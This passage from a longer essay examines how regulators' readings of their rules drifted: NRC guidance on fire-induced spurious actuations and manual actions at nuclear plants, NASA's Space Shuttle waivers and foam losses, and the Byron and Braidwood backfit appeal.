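Once a hot short occurred in a cable with several conductors, the probability that it would affect more than one target conductor was "over 80 percent". This is close to the situation in the example, but the other conductor affected may not control the one valve that matters. The figure also does not directly cover two valves whose conductors run in separate cables, although a single fire could damage both cables.

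NEI and the NRC staff both concluded from the tests that multiple spurious actuations, at once or in quick succession, could be relatively likely. The staff considered this enough to rule out both the single-actuation and the sequential readings. The tests also contradicted what the staff described as the industry's long-standing claim that spurious actuations were not credible at all.

Companies did not dispute that several conductors could short together, but they had reasonable objections to how the NRC used the test results. General Electric and others pointed out that the high probabilities applied only after the cable had been damaged. Most plants use heat-resistant thermoset insulation, and in the tests these cables generally took at least 30 minutes to become hot enough to fail. Commenters cited an average time to failure of 46.3 minutes, with spurious actuations beginning after 14.0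 to 85.7 minutes. A fire brigade might have put the fire out before the cables failed.

These times support an argument that the whole event is unlikely, but not the sequential reading. That reading depends on the interval between one actuation and the next, and two conductors that each take 46 minutes to fail can still fail at the same time.

General Electric and others also noted that the hot shorts usually ended quickly, when the conductors shorted to ground. That helps with equipment that returns to its original position once the current stops. But as Subudhi explains, if a hot short opens a closed motor-operated valve, the valve stays open after the short ends.

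TVA's objection was broader. Fire analyses already assumed that everything in the area burned at the outset, with no help from sprinklers or fire brigades. TVA argued that "one-at-a-time" was a milder assumption in a very conservative set, and that the NRC was now making it harsher while leaving the others unchanged. TVA reported that a trial of the new approach had found nothing above "green", the lowest significance level in the NRC's ranking of inspection findings. NEI also expected most findings to carry little risk, citing self-assessments at three plants.

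The staff replied to each of these points in much the same way. They said that the regulations assume fire damages every unprotected cable in the area, and that a licensee who believes its own cables are safer can apply for an exemption or a licence amendment. This was legally coherent but left the question of risk largely unanswered. The small number of tests chosen by the industry could not settle it either. They had shown that the assumption of a single spurious actuation was physically wrong for conductors in the same cable, but not how many plants had a dangerous pair of valves.

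### The letter the commissioners refused

The NRC had begun to look at the issue before the tests. Starting in 1997, a series of licensee reports described circuits that a fire could cause to fail in harmful ways, and in 1998 the staff began meeting with the industry about them. The staff also adopted enforcement discretion, under which the NRC would temporarily not act on such violations if the licensee put compensatory measures in place. In November 2000, the agency stopped inspecting this part of plants' fire protection because people were interpreting the rules so differently, and it did not resume until January 2005. For about four years, licensees could keep either reading without much risk that an inspector would challenge it.

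In October 2005 the NRC published the draft generic letter for comment. It asked all licensees to check their analyses, on the basis that fire could cause several actuations at once. Licensees whose plants fell short could modify the plants, request an exemption or amendment, or move to NFPA 805, a newer set of fire rules based on risk. All nine commenters were companies or groups from the industry, so none argued that the staff had been too lenient.

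In September 2006, Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations and head of its staff, told the commissioners that the staff intended to issue the letter (Reyes 2006, *Issuance of Generic Letter 2006-XX, "Post-Fire Safe-Shutdown Circuits Analysis Spurious Actuations"*). Two review committees had supported the letter after changes, one of them the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of technical experts. Reyes thought plants could keep running in the meantime because fire detection, suppression and other defences did not depend on the disputed analyses.

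The commissioners refused on 15 December. Their secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook, recorded three reasons in *Staff Requirements* (2006). The draft was not specific enough for a licensee to know what analysis would satisfy it. The staff had not made a compelling case for backfitting, which means imposing its position on plants the NRC had already approved. The agency also had time to get the answer right because of the other fire defences.

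The complaint about specificity was fair. The staff had written that licensees should consider all possible spurious actuations and their cumulative effect. In a room whose cables could operate 50 devices, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, not counting larger groups or the order in which the devices operate. NEI's warning about complexity had some merit, whether or not it read Question 5.3.10 correctly.

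The commissioners did not endorse the industry's interpretation. They told the staff to develop a clearly defined method of compliance, and wanted the result to have a "technically sound and traceable regulatory footprint". They also told the staff to use the results of CAROLFIRE, a new series of cable tests that the NRC was running.

### A settlement in guidance

In June 2008 the staff proposed a different approach in *Resolution of Issues Related to Fire-Induced Circuit Failures*, by Reyes's successor, Borchardt (2008). By then CAROLFIRE had also shown that circuits could fail too quickly for anyone to deal with one failure before the next. The new proposal divided the equipment into two classes.

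The first class is the train that the plant needs to reach and maintain hot shutdown, including its pumps, the valves along its flow path and essential instruments. Licensees had to protect it by the physical methods in III.G, taking multiple spurious actuations into account. The second class is other equipment that could interfere with a safe shutdown if it operated by mistake. Licensees had to consider multiple actuations there too, but they had more flexibility in addressing them, such as sending an operator to close a valve by hand.

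In the hypothetical plant, the licensee would have to protect the drain valves' cable if the shutdown train needed water from that tank. Otherwise, a reliable plan for closing a valve by hand might be enough.

Borchardt left the 1986 reply in force for alternative shutdown systems. Licensees still needed to consider only one spurious actuation or signal until operators had taken control from the alternative system. After that, they had to follow the fire protection programme that the NRC had approved for their plant. The staff made an exception for two plants that the NRC had specifically approved on the basis of a single actuation, and would consider revising their licensing basis if inspectors found a significant risk.

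The NRC's vote record, *Resolution of Issues Related to Fire-Induced Circuit Failures* (2008), shows that all four commissioners approved the plan. It gave licensees six months of enforcement discretion to find problems and another 30 months to fix them. Gregory Jaczko, who had supported the 2006 letter, objected to this timetable because the industry had already had more than ten years of enforcement discretion. He wanted the discretion to end once the guidance was complete, with six months for licensees to find and fix any remaining problems. Peter Lyons was more pleased with the plan but regretted that Appendix R was not clearer on the point. He asked the staff to consider whether the NRC should change the rule for future reactor designs.

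The staff thought it was too early to decide whether a new rule was appropriate. The commissioners had settled a long disagreement over 10 CFR 50.59 by rewording the regulation, but the NRC left Appendix R unchanged and relied on a better explanation of it.

Much of that explanation came from the industry. In December 2008 NEI sent the NRC a draft of the second revision of its guide, NEI 00-01, with methods for selecting which combinations of failures to analyse and for estimating how much risk they posed. Licensees therefore did not have to analyse every possible combination, which had been the main practical difficulty with the 2005 letter. NEI recommended correcting any combination that posed a significant risk, even if the plant's licensing basis did not require it. NEI also insisted that the guide did not change any plant's licensing basis, so engineers could deal with the cables while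 the legal disagreement continued. In late 2009 the NRC used the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.189 to endorse industry guidance on multiple actuations, and it set a deadline of November 2012.

### Compliance by 2012, and a new dispute

By the time GAO reported in October 2012, the operators of 47 reactors were moving to the risk-based rules or planned to. They would deal with multiple actuations as part of that change, and the November deadline applied only to the other 57 reactors, at 36 plants.

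Most of the operators subject to the deadline expected to meet it. In an industry survey covering 46 of the 57 reactors, seven respondents did not expect to. GAO interviewed operators at six plants. Four expected to finish on time, one had to wait for a later maintenance shutdown, and one thought other safety work might delay it until 2014. GAO did not choose the six plants at random, so their answers cannot be generalized to the whole industry, but like the survey, they suggest that most plants were close to finishing.

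These were the operators' own expectations, and the NRC did not have complete information on what they had done. Licensees did not have to report their solutions unless inspectors asked. NRC officials told GAO that they might request this information, but not before November 2013, a year after the deadline. They thought the answers could reveal a need for more work.

NRC officials and industry representatives also told GAO that no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely. This supports the commissioners' 2006 view that they had time, but it is weaker evidence that the old assumption was harmless, because a dangerous combination of valves matters only if a serious fire reaches the right cable.

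Experts from the NRC and the industry then studied circuit failures together, and in 2012 a joint panel published technical recommendations. Licensees soon began to use them, but during fire inspections, licensees and NRC inspectors disagreed about what the panel had intended. NEI drafted an appendix to its guide to explain the recommendations, but at public meetings the two sides could not agree on the appendix. Even the panel's term "latching", for equipment that stays in its new position after a hot short ends, had acquired different meanings.

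The NRC and EPRI brought the experts back to clarify what they had meant. Subudhi's report on the result, published in November 2017, defines "latching" and recommends how many hot shorts to consider in particular combinations. It also recommends assuming that a hot short lasts 20 minutes in an alternating-current control circuit and 40 minutes in a direct-current one. The report does not set regulatory requirements, but seven of its eight working-group members had served on the original panel, so they could explain their own recommendations five years after making them. By contrast, the NRC's 1997 memorandum on Question 5.3.10 came eleven years after the reply, by which time NRC reviewers had approved plants on both readings.

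## Exceptions that stayed in force: reactor fire protection and the Space Shuttle

Many reactors were already running when the NRC issued Appendix R, and some could not meet it as written. The agency accepted that strict compliance would add little safety at some of these plants, and it granted exemptions to licensees who showed that other features protected the plant equally well. By 2001 it had granted more than 900, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an audit of fire protection at US reactors. Licensees also departed from the rule without NRC approval and relied on temporary measures that stayed in place for years.

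### Sending a worker instead of protecting the cable

An operator manual action is a step that plant staff take by hand, outside the control room, to keep a fire from preventing a safe shutdown. For example, if a fire could burn the cable that controls a valve, the licensee may plan to send someone to turn the valve. Section III.G.2 of Appendix R allows licensees to protect a shutdown train with barriers and distance, but it does not mention manual actions. A plant licensed before 1979 therefore needed an exemption to rely on one. A newer plant could use manual actions if its licence permitted them and the licensee could show that they would not impair safe shutdown.

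Some licensees had used manual actions since Appendix R took effect in 1981, but most of the plants that rely on them started in the mid-1990s, after Thermo-Lag failed fire tests. Licensees had wrapped this material around cables as a one-hour or three-hour fire barrier, and it had passed its manufacturer's earlier tests. In 1992 the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency and its licensees had accepted falsified test results.

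*Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005) gives the advocacy group's account of what followed. The NRC declared the barriers inoperable in 1992 and spent six years meeting with licensees about how to restore compliance. In 1998 it issued 17 orders covering 24 reactors that still did not comply. The companies consented to the orders, which did not include manual actions as a remedy. Between 2000 and 2004, NRC inspectors found that a significant number of licensees had neither repaired the barriers nor separated the cables, and planned to send workers to operate the equipment by hand.

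NIRS wrote this to oppose a rule change and treats the licensees' conduct as deliberate lawbreaking. GAO confirms that inspectors found unapproved manual actions where the rule required barriers or separation, but it heard more ordinary explanations. Several licensees had documents, some from the 1980s, in which the NRC approved some of their manual actions but not others. Some said that NRC officials had approved actions verbally but never in writing. Others had copied an action the NRC had approved for a similar situation. NRC officials added that inspectors may have let unapproved actions pass because they believed the actions were safe.

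The clearest case of interpretive drift is licensees copying exceptions granted to other plants. Whether a manual action will work depends on conditions at the particular plant, such as how far the worker has to walk, whether smoke will fill the corridor, and how long the pump can run before somebody has to reach it. The NRC could judge these conditions for the plant that had applied, but a second licensee that copied the exception was treating it as a general interpretation of what the rule allowed.

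The number of manual actions could be large even where the NRC had approved them. One site relied on 584, which the agency had approved in 15 exemptions. At another, staff would have to complete more than 20 actions within 25 minutes to shut down safely in a fire. NIRS reports that the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had over 100 unapproved manual actions.

Manual actions worked during the Browns Ferry fire, when staff kept the reactors cool through alternative switching, hand operation and temporary wiring. Even so, the NRC's review group recommended better separation of the cables, with barriers and sprinklers, rather than more reliance on improvisation.

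In March 2005 the NRC tried to settle the matter with an amendment to Appendix R that would have allowed feasible and reliable manual actions in areas with automatic fire detection and suppression. Industry officials thought the suppression requirement would be expensive without clearly improving safety, and that licensees would still need to ask for exemptions. NIRS objected that the change would legalise the violations and end the exemption process, in which the public could challenge a licensee's analysis. It also quoted an NRC employee's complaint that the industry was threatening the agency with a thousand exemption requests.

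The NRC withdrew the proposal a year later. In June 2006 it gave licensees until March 2009 to apply for exemptions or modify their plants, and maintained that unapproved manual actions had violated the rule since 1981. That may well have been the agency's official position throughout, but a licensee has little reason to suspect a violation when an inspector sees a manual action, thinks it is safe and writes nothing down.

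### Fire watches that lasted for years

While a barrier is faulty, a licensee may use an interim compensatory measure without asking the NRC first, as long as it follows its approved fire protection programme. Most of these measures are fire watches, in which employees stay at one spot or patrol the plant, looking for signs of fire. NRC regulations require licensees to correct the fault promptly but set no time limit. In 1997 the NRC warned that it would consider enforcement if a licensee missed the first available opportunity to make the repair and could not justify the delay.

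At one reactor GAO visited, staff had kept up fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in the fire barriers. NRC inspectors had also reported that some plants relied too heavily on hourly patrols when they should have been making repairs.

The NRC was responsible for some of the delay. In 1993 it ran small-scale tests on Hemyc, another common cable wrap, and called the results inconclusive, although its Inspector General later reported that Hemyc had failed. The agency did not begin large-scale tests until 2001, and these showed that the wrap could not serve as a one-hour barrier. In 2006, the NRC told licensees that their Hemyc installations might not conform to their licences.

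The length of time matters because the risk accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that a room has a 1 percent chance of a fire each year. The chance of a fire is about 0.08 percent during a one-month repair, but nearly 5 percent over five years. A patrol that is somewhat worse than a sound barrier may be reasonable for the month. To justify five years of patrols, the licensee would need to show that they protect the room about as well as the barrier would, or that a fire there would do little harm.

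### What GAO found in 2008

GAO carried out its audit between September 2007 and June 2008. Its staff visited 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites. Those 10 sites housed 20 of the country's 104 reactors. The staff chose them to cover all four NRC regions, older and newer plants, both main reactor types and a range of safety records. At each site they interviewed managers and the NRC's resident inspectors, and examined records of manual actions and compensatory measures. They also watched part of one of the fire inspections the NRC conducts every three years.

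GAO did not pick the sites at random, so its examples cannot show how many plants had kept fire watches for five years or relied on hundreds of manual actions. The NRC could not easily have provided those totals either. It did not require licensees to report their manual actions, and although its inspectors mentioned them in reports on individual plants, nobody compiled the results. The agency also had no central record of compensatory measures, even long-lasting ones. It tracked exemptions until 2001, then stopped because licensees were requesting fewer of them. The existing records were partly online and partly on microfiche.

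NRC inspectors often relied on the licensee's own documents to find out whether the agency had approved a departure from the rules. In the first week of an inspection, they told the licensee which documents they needed so that its staff could find them before the inspectors returned. NRC regional officials told GAO that complicated licensing bases and the difficulty of tracking documents made fire safety hard to inspect.

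Resident inspectors told GAO that they reviewed their plants' lists of faults every day and always knew which compensatory measures were in force. But this information rarely reached NRC headquarters, the only place where anyone could have compared all the plants. One commissioner agreed that the agency needed a central database but noted that the lack of one did not necessarily mean that safety had suffered.

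GAO recommended that the NRC create a database of exemptions, manual actions and compensatory measures. It also recommended that the NRC define how long a compensatory measure could last, identify those that had exceeded the limit, assess their importance to safety and set deadlines for ending them. Its other two recommendations were to obtain proof that cable wraps worked and to set a date for guidance on multiple spurious actuations.

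### The NRC's reply

Klein (2008), then the NRC's chairman, replied in a letter to congressional committees that September. He accepted that long reliance on compensatory measures was not ideal, but wrote that their duration "does not introduce a safety concern". The NRC judged existing compensatory measures and manual actions sufficient because plants had several layers of fire protection and inspectors regularly examined a sample of the measures. He wrote that further work on fire protection would make the agency more confident in this judgement.

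In April 2009 the NRC went further, telling Congress that adequate compensatory measures gave comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". If that is right, calling a measure "interim" has no safety significance. Yet under the agency's earlier guidance, delay was a reason for possible enforcement. The argument from several layers of protection is reasonable for a single missing barrier, but it is less reassuring when the regulator has no overall record of where barriers are missing and for how long. Even if the measures inspectors sampled were working, that does not establish that every five-year fire watch protects as well as the barrier it replaced.

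The NRC reported that in December 2009 it had finished a central database of fire protection exemptions, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. The database left out the departures that the NRC knew least about, which were compensatory measures and manual actions that had no exemption. GAO had also recommended a time limit on compensatory measures and more testing of cable wraps, but it closed both recommendations as not implemented. The NRC considered more testing unnecessary because manufacturers had done further tests and plants had made modifications or obtained approvals.

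Meanwhile, in July 2008, the commissioners told the staff to establish a baseline from recent plant data, as Vietti-Cook recorded. They suggested using the number and type of open fire protection faults in 2007 and how licensees had compensated for them. From 2009 the NRC and EPRI collected figures on "long-term" compensatory measures, those older than 18 months, from plants that were not moving to NFPA 805, the newer, risk-informed fire rules. The NRC thus had the kind of threshold GAO had recommended, but it used it for counting and did not require licensees to end a measure after 18 months.

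GAO's 2012 follow-up reports that the number of plant areas with long-term measures rose between June and December 2011. NRC officials believed that licensees were using the measures while they dealt with multiple spurious actuations, but had not done an analysis to confirm this. Five of the six plants GAO contacted in this group had introduced compensatory measures for that reason. The officials at first expected the number to fall after the November 2012 deadline, but by August they were no longer sure.

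### Waivers on the Space Shuttle

NASA kept a record of its exceptions. The Space Shuttle's designers had set detailed requirements for every part and for the whole vehicle, and over the years NASA often found hardware that did not meet them. It could redesign the hardware, or managers could grant a waiver, which meant accepting the risk and flying with the defect. Before managers could grant a waiver, engineers had to analyse the danger and conclude that failure was sufficiently unlikely. A waiver for a critical system covered a flaw that could destroy the orbiter, which carried the crew.

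Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports figures gathered by the newspaper *Florida Today*. When Columbia took off on its last flight in January 2003, NASA had 1,672 waivers in force for critical systems, twice as many as at the launch of Challenger in 1986. It had nearly 6,000 waivers across all systems. Most had been in place since a purge that followed the Challenger accident.

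An old waiver can still be valid, because a sound analysis of an unchanged part may hold for decades. But after the Columbia accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver and found thousands for parts that no longer flew, systems it had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. Others were duplicates. About 500 waivers remained after the review. Regular reviews would surely have removed many of the obsolete ones earlier.

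Cancelling a waiver for an unused part removes no danger, so the smaller number did not by itself make the Shuttle 90 percent safer. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, claimed only that managers could now concentrate on the real problems. After an engine malfunction on a launch in 1999, an outside team had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who decided whether to launch.

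### How foam loss became acceptable

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. The foam broke through the wing's heat protection, and hot gas entered through the hole as the shuttle descended.

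The Shuttle's design requirements had prohibited any debris from leaving the critical zone of the tank during ascent, apart from material that heat would normally wear away. The designers had therefore assumed that only tiny fragments would hit the orbiter, whose heat protection was so delicate in places that a thumbnail could mark it. On the first Shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known what would happen.

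NASA kept flying the Shuttle even though foam kept coming off. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs exist. In 1986 the Shuttle's programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that the foam damage was an example of how well NASA managed risk. The Columbia board notes that that accident also involved a breach of a design requirement that managers had learned to tolerate. Gas had leaked past the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the Challenger case.

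Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge covering a fitting that joined the orbiter to the tank. The board traced each known loss of foam from this ramp and NASA's response to it. Missions did not always launch in numerical order, and STS-107, Columbia's last mission, flew after STS-113.

| Mission | Foam missing from the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
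| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Opened an anomaly and closed it after repairing the orbiter, without documenting any correction of the cause |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a gouge 28 inches across | Opened an anomaly and closed it on the theory that trapped gas had pushed the foam off; made vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two offices opened anomalies and closed them for different reasons |
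| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None; nobody noticed until the accident investigation |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None; nobody noticed until the accident investigation |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declined to open an anomaly; asked for a study |
| STS-107, January 2003 | The piece that struck Columbia's wing | Treated the strike as a maintenance matter during the flight |

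Once NASA formally classified a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", a particular NASA organisation had to solve it, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. After STS-7, managers met this deadline by repairing the damage, although the foam could come off again.

The two offices that dealt with STS-50 reached incompatible conclusions. The office responsible for integrating the Shuttle's parts called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat whose circumstances were unlikely to recur. The foam fitted this definition poorly, because the loss on STS-50 was the third known from the same ramp. Over the whole programme, the ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 missions with good enough pictures.

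After STS-112 the team that studied launch photographs recommended opening another anomaly. Senior managers refused and told the tank project to find the root cause and propose a remedy. They first set a deadline of 5 December 2002, which was after STS-113's planned launch on 10 November, and later postponed it until after STS-107 returned. If they had opened an anomaly, somebody would have had to answer it before STS-113 flew. At the readiness review for that mission, managers formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses. The board considered this one of the decisions most directly linked to the loss of Columbia.

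The managers' experience with foam was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Foam had come off on most missions and no orbiter had been lost to it, but the pieces varied in size and could strike different places. If foam had a 1 percent chance of destroying the orbiter on each flight, there would still be about a one in three chance of flying more than a hundred missions without such a loss.

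The board thought the people responsible for cost and schedule had too much control over safety requirements. It compared NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where a programme manager needs approval from two separate organisations to adjust a requirement. One has final authority over the technical requirements and the other checks compliance. The Navy's reactor programme also keeps a record of the reasons for every technical requirement, so anyone considering a change can look up the original intent. The board recommended that NASA give an independent engineering authority control over requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

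### No list, and a list that nobody revisited

To review all its plants' exceptions in 2008, the NRC would first have had to compile a list of them. NASA already had a list, but it ran to thousands of waivers, many of them obsolete, and needed shortening. According to Kelly, at least five oversight groups had criticised NASA's waiver system before the review that followed Columbia. NASA purged its waivers twice, both times after losing a crew.

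NASA's experience suggests that the database GAO wanted would not have been enough without the time limits that the NRC rejected. Even a deadline can fail if the people it would inconvenience decide whether it applies. NASA's anomaly process required an answer before the next launch, but after STS-112 managers avoided that deadline by putting the problem in a different category. At reactors, licensees could start a fire watch on their own authority, and the NRC had set no deadline for ending it.

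The consequences in the two cases differed greatly. Licensees reported 125 reactor fires between 1995 and 2007, and the NRC classified all of them as having limited safety significance. The Shuttle accident therefore does not show that the reactor exceptions were equally dangerous. But the fire record is a weaker test of those exceptions than it may appear, because most of the fires were outside the areas needed for safe shutdown or started when the reactor was shut down for refuelling.

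## A stricter reading imposed after approval: Byron and Braidwood

Most of the readings described so far gave licensees or managers more freedom, but at Byron and Braidwood, two nuclear stations in Illinois with two reactors each, the NRC imposed a stricter one. In 2015 the agency told their operator, Exelon, that safety analyses it had approved in 2001 and 2004 did not meet its requirements. Exelon appealed twice and won the second appeal. The outcome depended on a regulation that limits when the NRC may reverse its approval of a plant.

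### The backfit rule

That regulation, 10 CFR 50.109, dates from 1970. The early version let the NRC demand more of a licensed plant if this would provide "substantial additional protection", but GAO pointed out in 1985 that it did not describe how the agency was to decide that. The commissioners rewrote it that year. A federal court struck down the new version in 1987 because the NRC could have used it to weigh costs when deciding how much protection is adequate. In 1988 the NRC reissued the rule, changing only what the court had objected to, and the court upheld it.

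The current text of the eCFR's *Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new regulation or from a new or different staff position interpreting one. A changed interpretation can therefore lead to a backfit even if the regulation stays the same. Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must normally show in a written analysis that it would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost at that plant.

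The NRC can skip the analysis when a change is a matter of adequate protection for the public, or when it is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with its licence, the NRC's rules or the licensee's own written commitments. The second situation is known as the compliance exception, and the agency must document its reasons for using it. The NRC's manual on the rule, *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), explains that costs play no part in either situation.

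The backfit rule generally does not apply to relaxations. An NRC reviewer can accept a looser reading for one plant without a backfit analysis, but a colleague who later wants to restore the stricter reading may have to produce one.

### What the authors of the exception intended

A regulator could use the compliance exception to avoid the cost-benefit test almost every time, because it can present nearly any new interpretation as a discovery that the plant never complied. For example, an inspector who decides that a "closed" fire door must be locked can say that every unlocked door has been a violation since the plant opened.

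When the commissioners published the rule in 1985, they explained that the exception was for licensees who had failed to meet the agency's "known and established standards" because of an "omission or mistake of fact". They added that "new or modified interpretations of what constitutes compliance would not fall within the exception". Exelon's *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016) quotes this passage.

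Original intent is rarely stated so directly on the point that people later dispute. However, the limit appears only in the explanation, so someone who reads the regulation alone will not find it. The passage also leaves open what counts as an established standard or a mistake of fact, and most of the Byron and Braidwood dispute was about those two terms.

### A steam valve that may have to pass water

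The pressurizer is a tank that controls the pressure in a reactor's cooling system. It normally holds water with steam above it. If the pressure rises too high, safety valves at the top open to let out steam, and they should close again once the pressure falls. Byron and Braidwood also have power-operated relief valves, which operators can isolate by closing a second valve in the same line.

If the emergency cooling system comes on by mistake while the reactor is running, the reactor shuts down automatically, but the pumps keep adding water. The pumps at these plants include charging pumps that can reach about 2,600 pounds per square inch, enough to force the valves open. Unless operators stop the pumps in time, the pressurizer fills and the valves discharge water, although the safety valves were built for steam. If a valve then sticks open, the reactor loses coolant through it. Westinghouse,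 which supplied reactors of this type, had written to its customers about such events in 1993.

The plants' safety analysis report sorts events into four classes, from normal operation (Condition I) to the rarest accidents (Condition IV). An accidental start of the emergency cooling system is in Condition II (faults of moderate frequency), and a small loss-of-coolant accident is in Condition III (infrequent faults). The licensee had committed to follow a 1973 engineering standard under which a Condition II event must not turn into something more serious unless another, independent fault occurs. This rule is meant to ensure that the most likely events do the least harm.

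A valve that sticks because water has passed through it is not an independent fault. Jackson (2014), in *Braidwood Station, Units 1 and 2, and Byron Station*, an internal NRC evaluation, describes the result as a Condition III accident that would happen as often as a Condition II event. Jackson accepts that adding water in this way would neither damage the fuel nor burst the cooling system. The concern is that the valve could stick open, because the event would not escalate if the valve closed.

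### How the expected proof changed

NRC staff considered the valves in 2001, when they reviewed a request to raise the four reactors' power. They consulted the agency's leading expert on such valves, looked at tests EPRI had run on the same type after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and judged that the valves would probably close. According to NRC correspondence, the agency approved the power increase on 4 May 2001 and, on 26 August 2004, a change in the pressure at which the valves open.

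Over the next eleven years, NRC staff came to expect more proof. The table is based on Exelon's appeal and a marked-up draft of the second appeal panel's report, which the NRC has released.

| Date | Text | Position on valves that pass water |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2004 | Staff evaluations for Byron and Braidwood | Accepted the valves on the strength of tests and expert judgement |
| 2005 | Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-29, a notice to licensees | A licensee needs qualified valves if its analysis relies on them |
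| 2006 | Staff evaluation for Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania | Cited the 2005 notice but still relied on the EPRI tests |
| 2007 | Update of the standard review plan | Reviewers may assume that a valve closes only if it is qualified for water |
| 2015 | Draft revision of the 2005 notice | Analysts should also apply the single-failure assumption, under which one component fails in addition to the original fault |
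| October 2015 | Backfit for Byron and Braidwood | Objected that the licensee had not supplied water qualification documents under the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) |

The 1973 ban on escalation stayed the same, but the evidence a licensee needed to show that it met the ban changed, in particular the meaning of "qualified". In 2001 a good test result was enough, but by October 2015 the staff wanted formal documents. The intermediate steps were all in guidance or in evaluations of single plants, so this looks like interpretive drift towards strictness, at least until the staff openly imposed the stricter reading on Exelon.

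Samuel Miranda, an NRC engineer, wrote both the 2005 notice and the backfit. He would not accept that description, because in his view the 2001 staff had made an error and he was correcting it.

### The backfit and the first appeal

The staff reexamined the valves in 2011 while reviewing another power increase. They concluded that there was no evidence for the earlier belief that the valves were qualified for water. On 9 October 2015 the NRC told Exelon that the plants did not comply with several design requirements. It acknowledged that this was a change of position, and therefore a backfit, but relied on the compliance exception and did no cost-benefit analysis.

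Exelon first appealed to William Dean, the director of the office that had issued the backfit, arguing that reviewers had examined the same question in 2001 and accepted the company's answer. Dean rejected the appeal in May 2016. He said the ban on escalation was the established standard. In his view, the mistake of fact was that earlier reviewers had thought the valves were qualified for water when they were not. Exelon noticed that Dean's letter quoted the 1985 sentence about omissions and mistakes of fact but left out the next one, about new interpretations.

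In June Exelon appealed to Victor McCree, the NRC's executive director for operations. It agreed that a Condition II event must not escalate, but said the disagreement was over what a licensee had to show about a valve. The two documents the staff relied on dated from 2005 and 2007, after the approvals, and neither was binding. The ASME article the staff cited covered valves needed to protect against excessive pressure, but the valves were not needed for that in these events. Exelon argued that if the NRC could call its own change of view a mistake of fact, the exception would "consume the backfit rule".

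### What the panel found

McCree appointed a panel and asked it five questions, including whether the approvals had rested on a mistake and what the established standard for the valves was. According to the draft report, the NRC staff did not have to assume that a safety valve would fail after passing water if they judged, on a well-informed engineering basis, that failure was sufficiently unlikely. The panel held that this standard applied in 2001 and 2004 and still applied in 2016. In NRC documents, "qualified" had long meant that a general demonstration, such as the EPRI tests, had shown that a valve could do the job.

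The panel found no evidence that the licensee had claimed ASME certification for water, or that the 2001 reviewers believed such certification existed. The reviewers, who were among the agency's most experienced people in the field, knew what evidence they had and made a judgement about it. The demand for ASME certification first appeared in the backfit.

The panel agreed with the staff that the ban on escalation was an established standard for these plants, and that a valve that stuck open would violate it. But the ban did not specify how to qualify a valve, so it could not by itself support the backfit. The NRC had left related questions open for decades. A footnote in its design criteria described the agency's position on passive failures in fluid systems as "under development", and the footnote was still there in 2005, according to a staff paper from that year.

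The panel concluded that the backfit was a new or modified interpretation, and McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016. Morgan Lewis' *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016) notes that he repeatedly acknowledged the technical concerns but decided the case on whether the backfit met the threshold for the compliance exception.

The panel's conclusion about the rule is persuasive, because the staff could not point to any text from before 2005 that required the proof they were demanding. But the standard the panel identified is very forgiving. If a valve complies whenever well-informed reviewers judge it unlikely to stick, almost any careful review will satisfy the standard, even one that reaches the wrong answer. A margin note in the draft also reserves space for the "new idea" that the 2001 reviewer thought the valves had already been approved to discharge water in this event. If the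 reviewer had been wrong about that, Dean's claim of a mistake of fact would have had more support.

The NRC's research office estimated for the panel that always keeping the pressurizer from overfilling would lower the chance of core damage by at most 1.5 in 10 million a year per reactor, or about 1 in 55,000 for four reactors over 30 years. The panel cautioned that such estimates are not the only measure of safety, since the ban on escalation exists to provide layers of defence. It also advised Exelon to avoid sending water through steam valves, even if the licensing basis allowed it. It recommended training operators to stop the event before the pressurizer filled, and using the relief valves as well as the safety valves.

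### Miranda's dissent

Miranda had worked on reactor safety for more than 40 years, 25 of them at Westinghouse. He had retired from the NRC in mid-2014, before it issued the backfit. He set out his objections in a petition, in conference calls with NRC staff, and later in Miranda (2020), *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081*.

Miranda points out that the operators of five other reactors had already solved the problem by upgrading their power-operated relief valves to safety grade and qualifying them to pass water. He dates the work at Salem Units 1 and 2 to 1997, at Millstone Unit 3 to 1998 and at Diablo Canyon Units 1 and 2 to July 2004, a few weeks before the NRC's second approval for Byron and Braidwood. None of the operators needed a backfit order. He believes that the upgrades were faster and cheaper than Exelon's appeals, and that no comparable case exists for relying on the safety valves.

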